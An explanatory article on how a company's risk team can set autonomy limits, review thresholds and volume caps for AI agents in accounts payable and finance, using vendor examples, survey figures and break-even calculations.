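C3 AI, a software company, tested its invoice agent in its own accounts-payable department before offering it to customers. Levi (2026) writes in *How C3 AI’s Finance Team Automated Invoice Triage Inside Its SOX Controls* that internal audit first asked whether it could defend every one of the agent's transactions to an external auditor. Internal audit signed off only after the agent had processed real invoices correctly. The agent began with a narrow range of invoices and heavy review, and a person still reviews most invoices. C3 set every threshold to favor skipping an invoice over posting a wrong one. Levi gives no volumes or error rates, and the published article still contains a drafting note to add them.

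If internal auditors approve an agent, they will later have to test their own decision. It would be better for the accounts-payable manager to propose the agent's limits, the risk team to approve or reduce them, and internal audit to report on whether the evidence supports them.

Sometimes an agent can act alone by default, without anyone at the company having signed off on it. Ramp, which sells expense software, has an agent that checks employees' spending against company policy. According to Ramp's *Use Policy Agent for approvals*, new customers who keep the default workflows may find automatic approval already switched on. The agent runs only on live expenses, so a customer who wants to test it first has to change the workflow to send expenses to a person. Hiding the agent's recommendations from reviewers doesn't stop it from approving expenses. A risk team should therefore check the software's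 current settings before discussing what the agent should be allowed to do.

Many companies also depend on outsiders to understand their agents. Avalara reports that 76% of respondents lack dedicated expertise in the finance department. That figure includes the 20% who rely on their IT department (a reasonable arrangement), 20% who rely on the vendor, and 16% who have nobody responsible. In addition, 29% rely mainly on a vendor's reputation and contract terms, with no formal technical or compliance requirements.

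### From a list of actions to a set of limits

The manufacturer's risk team could make the decision in six steps.

1. **List the actions.** The list should come from the agent's tools and logins, because a product sold as an "invoice agent" may also be able to email suppliers and edit their records.

2. **Rank them by consequence and reversibility.** The action classes described earlier are a starting point. MGI Research adds a stricter test, under which an action counts as irreversible if undoing it takes manual repair, a message to a customer, a financial adjustment or a conversation with an auditor. Taken literally, this would make every ledger posting irreversible, since a correcting entry is a financial adjustment. That seems too strict for one $4,000 invoice, but about right for 3,000 invoices with the same mistake.

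3. **Estimate the error rate for each action.** The team needs verified outcomes for each type of invoice, and reviewers' past decisions may not be good enough. In Ramp's *How To Build Agents Users Can Trust*, the company's engineers found that finance teams often approved reasonable expenses that broke the policy, so they built test sets with carefully checked answers.

4. **Limit amounts and volumes.** A limit per invoice does little if the agent can pay a thousand invoices under it, so the team also needs limits per supplier and per day. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends authority that expires after a set time. MGI tells firms to treat a threshold that nobody has written down as if it didn't exist.

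5. **Choose the review.** The options include approval beforehand, a delay in which a person can step in, and sampling afterwards. A delay works only if it ends while the action is still reversible. If the bank accepts recalls until 4 p.m. and the treasurer reads the payment report at 5 p.m., the treasurer can't stop anything.

6. **Decide what would reopen the question.** Triggers might include a new model, a set number of errors in a month, a new kind of supplier or a change in the law. Somebody also has to know how to switch the agent off. In Avalara's survey, 46% had incident plans that were untested or unfinished.

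MGI also lists three conditions that rule out autonomy however good the agent is: a named person is legally accountable for the conclusion, the customer values dealing with a human, or the output feeds into published results. MGI advises teams that are unsure between two levels to choose the more restrictive one.

BNY seems to have reasoned in a similar way about its payments agent. Microsoft says the bank deliberately kept the agent's job small, though the technology could have done more, because one misrouted payment can freeze a billion-dollar transfer. Ramp lets its customers choose how much a person reviews. A cautious customer can require a person to review every expense above $50. Ramp itself often has a person review only the expenses the agent flags as suspicious, and says the agent handles more than 65% of its own approvals alone.

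### When a review pays for itself

The fifth step involves a trade-off that the team can calculate. Reviewing an invoice costs the same whether the invoice is for $200 or $20,000, but the loss a review might prevent grows with the amount. The break-even amount is

*cost of a review / (error rate × share of the loss not recovered × catch rate)*

Assume that the manufacturer's agent gets 0.3% of payments wrong, that the company fails to recover a quarter of each wrong payment, and that reviewers catch 70% of errors. A review costs $2.50, or five minutes of a clerk's time at $30 an hour. Then the break-even amount is

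*$2.50 / (0.003 × 0.25 × 0.70) ≈ $4,760*

Reviewing an invoice saves more than it costs only when the invoice is above $4,760. For the average invoice of $4,000, review costs $2.50 and prevents an expected loss of $2.10. Reviewing all 10,000 invoices would therefore cost $25,000 a month and prevent $21,000 of losses. The reviewers' time is much better spent on the 100 invoices above $50,000, where review costs $250 in total and prevents about $5,250 of losses.

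The result is sensitive to the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Break-even amount |
|---|---|
| None | $4,760 |
| Catch rate of 35% instead of 70% | $9,520 |
| Error rate of 1.45%, as on the manufacturer's full mix of invoices | $985 |
| Error rate of 10%, as on invoices without a purchase order | $143 |
| Nothing recovered from a wrong payment | $1,190 |
| Review cost of $10 instead of $2.50 | $19,050 |

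If the catch rate halves, the review threshold under the formula rises from $4,760 to $9,520, but the manufacturer should find out why its reviewers miss so much before it stops reviewing the invoices in between.

The error rate is also an estimate. If the 0.3% came from three errors in 1,000 checked invoices, the true rate could be nearly 0.8%, which would put the break-even amount at about $1,830. A cautious team would use the lower threshold until it had checked more invoices.

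### Where the arithmetic fails

The formula treats errors as accidents that occur at a steady rate, but the threshold itself changes that rate because thieves can adapt to it. A thief who learns that nobody reads invoices below $4,760 will send invoices for $4,700, and 20 of them would bring in $94,000. To make the threshold harder to exploit, the manufacturer can check some small invoices at random, cap what it pays a new supplier in the first few months, and have a person review any payment to a recently changed account, whatever the amount.

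Correlated errors are a second problem, because they can make the worst month far worse without changing the average. At a 0.3% error rate, the manufacturer expects 30 wrong payments a month. The average would be the same if the agent made no errors for 99 months and 3,000 in the hundredth. A month with 30 errors costs about $30,000 in unrecovered money, while a month with 3,000 would cost $3 million, which is more than the $2.5 million materiality threshold. Reviewers' 70% catch rate might not hold for these errors either, because a reviewer could spot the pattern and stop them all, or find the agent's explanation convincing and approve them all. A daily cap on payments would limit the loss in either case.

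Single large payments are hard to average for a different reason. By the formula, leaving the contractor's $600,000 invoice unreviewed has an expected cost of only $450. But the company could lose $540,000 if it pays the invoice twice, as in the earlier example, and it makes too few payments of that size for the good outcomes to balance the bad one. The 0.3% also comes mostly from small invoices. For so much money, comparing the payment with the contractor's latest statement would be a better check than a five-minute look.

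A company can't use the formula to decide whether to meet a legal duty. It can't skip a required sanctions check, even if the expected fine is lower than the cost of checking. In the US, the Treasury can penalise a sanctions violation even if the company didn't know it was committing one. Similarly, a CFO who has to certify the accounts can't leave that judgement to an agent, even if the agent's average error is small. The formula can only help the company choose among options that meet the duty.

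### Four actions compared

The table applies the steps to four actions. The limits are illustrations for the manufacturer and would differ elsewhere.

| Action | How hard to undo | What the agent may do alone | What a person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code an invoice | Easy, with a correcting entry | Code invoices with a purchase order, up to $5,000 | Checks a sample, and every invoice without an order |
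| Change a supplier's bank details | The record is easy to restore, but payments already sent may be lost | Collect the request and compare it with the file | One calls the supplier, and another approves the change |
| Post a quarter-end entry | Easy before results come out, hard afterwards | Post recurring entries up to $25,000 each and $250,000 in total | Approves all estimates and anything above the limits |
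| Close a sanctions alert | Hard once the payment has gone | Gather the evidence and suggest a decision | Decides and records the reason |

#### Coding an invoice

A wrong code loses no cash, so the break-even calculation uses the cost of fixing it instead. If that is $100, reviewing every invoice saves money only when the agent miscodes more than 3.6% of them ($2.50 divided by 70% of $100). The manufacturer's agent miscodes 0.5% of invoices with purchase orders and 10% of those without, so the table treats the two groups differently.

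Sampling may be too slow to find a systematic error, such as recording the monthly maintenance bill as equipment. The manufacturer could have a person review any invoice that the agent is about to record as equipment, because there are fewer of these and each one affects profit for years.

#### Changing a supplier's bank details

Changing a supplier's bank details involves no amount, so a dollar limit doesn't restrict it. If the request is forged, the company can lose everything it pays to the new account before somebody notices. Suppose that comes to $150,000, none of it recoverable, and that calling the supplier on a number already on file catches 90% of forgeries. If the call takes half an hour and costs $15, it pays for itself when more than one request in 9,000 is forged.

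Whether an agent may change supplier records alone is one of the easier decisions, and vendors seem to agree that it should not. Tipalti's *AI in Accounts Payable* has agents classify, match and route invoices but leaves payment release and changes to supplier records to people. The safest arrangement is to give the agent a login that cannot edit those records. The agent can still help by flagging, for example, that an email requesting a change came from a domain registered last week.

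#### Posting a quarter-end entry

How easily an entry like this can be reversed depends on the date. The manufacturer's accountants can correct a September entry on October 5 without anyone outside the company knowing. By November 5, the company has reported its results, and the same correction may need a discussion with the audit committee. The company could therefore tighten the agent's limits as the reporting date approaches.

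The kind of entry matters too. MGI distinguishes automated controls, which apply a documented method that an auditor can check, from management review controls, where a named person is responsible for the conclusion. Recording $20,000 of rent under a signed lease falls under automated controls, while estimating what the company will owe on a warranty dispute falls under management review. MGI puts estimates that affect earnings in its "human only" category, yet it also says that AI can prepare the analysis behind them. Letting AI prepare the analysis seems more practical, provided the accountant works from the source documents and not just the agent's summary.

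The limits in the table cap the total value of autonomous entries at a tenth of the $2.5 million materiality threshold, so even if every entry were wrong in the same direction, the combined error would probably be immaterial. One of Deloitte's examples suggests why larger entries still need a person. The Canadian financial company EQB had agents reproduce a quarterly report in about ten minutes instead of three days, with 91% accuracy, which is excellent for a first draft but too low for published accounts.

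#### Closing a sanctions alert

Companies and banks compare the names of people they pay with government lists of people and organisations they may not deal with. The software raises an alert for every resemblance, and nearly all alerts are false. If one alert in 2,000 is a true match, an agent that closes every alert is right 99.95% of the time but misses every true match.

The team therefore needs to know what share of true matches the agent would miss. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1%, the team would have to test it on 300 true matches and find no misses. At one true match a month, collecting them would take 25 years, so the team has to build test cases from sanctioned names, with the kinds of misspellings and aliases found in real cases.

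Closing a true match is also much worse than escalating a harmless alert, because the company may break the law, whereas an unnecessary escalation takes an analyst only a few minutes. PYMNTS's *Businesses Move to Rein In AI in the Shift to Autonomous Finance* describes a typical compromise, in which a compliance agent gathers documents from sanctions lists and internal databases but doesn't file reports with regulators by itself. Some alerts are simple enough to close automatically, for instance when the sanctioned person died years before the supplier was born. A fixed rule can close these, and a rule is much easier for an examiner to test than an agent is.

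### How fast to raise the limits

The best argument for moving faster is that needless review costs money. Under the assumptions above, the manufacturer loses $4,000 a month by reviewing everything. Doing without an agent probably costs more. ApprovalMax cites a figure from the research firm Ardent Partners of $9.84 per invoice on average, which would come to $98,400 a month for the manufacturer. Clerks also make mistakes, so a company that waits for a perfect agent will still have errors in the meantime.

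In a survey of 102 CFOs by the consulting firm Bain, 41% of those who had fully deployed some kind of AI rated the outcome as strongly positive, compared with 25% of those still running pilots. Bain concludes that the return depends mainly on how far a company scales its AI. But companies also tend to scale the projects that worked, which would produce the same gap.

Ramp's *Policy Agent Overview* claims that early customers cut manual reviews by about 85% while keeping accuracy above 99%. Ramp doesn't define accuracy, but even a 1% error rate may be acceptable for employees' expenses. On 10,000 lunches at $60, errors would affect $6,000 of spending. At the same rate, they would affect $400,000 of the manufacturer's invoices. Ramp's record is therefore good evidence for automating expenses, but it does little to support automating supplier payments.

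One argument for limiting an agent's autonomy is its speed. Lloyd Blankfein, the former head of Goldman Sachs, recalled in Fortune (2026) that everyone on the trading floor where he started could hear a mistake. Software can now carry out 70,000 transactions before anybody notices a mistake. That is seven months of the manufacturer's invoices, and 210 of them would be wrong at an error rate of 0.3%. But Blankfein was talking about trading, where prices move within seconds, and most invoices can wait a day. A volume cap also answers much of his objection, because it would stop the agent long before the 70,000th transaction.

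The state of companies' controls is a stronger reason for caution. In Avalara's survey, 30% hadn't updated their internal controls for agents in the past year. One US respondent complained that the agent acts in milliseconds while compliance reviews take hours. In Deloitte's survey, 42% said they wanted to do more with agents than they currently could, because they first needed stronger controls. These companies need to fix their own processes before they can tell whether their agents are ready for more authority.

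Most companies have options between full autonomy and no agent. The manufacturer could let the agent prepare every invoice now, keep human approval for three more months, and use that time to verify 3,000 results. Under the assumptions above, this would cost about $12,000 more than dropping review at once, far less than one unrecovered duplicate payment of $540,000. Spending three months checking low-value coding makes less sense, because errors there cost little and the company can correct them.

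The people who make this decision are often under pressure to make it quickly. In Avalara's survey, 92% of respondents felt moderate or significant career pressure to show that their investment in agents was paying off, and only 7% said their company put governance ahead of speed. A finance chief in that position has a personal reason to raise the limits, so the risk team should have to agree to any increase. Anyone responsible for the process should be able to lower a limit immediately.
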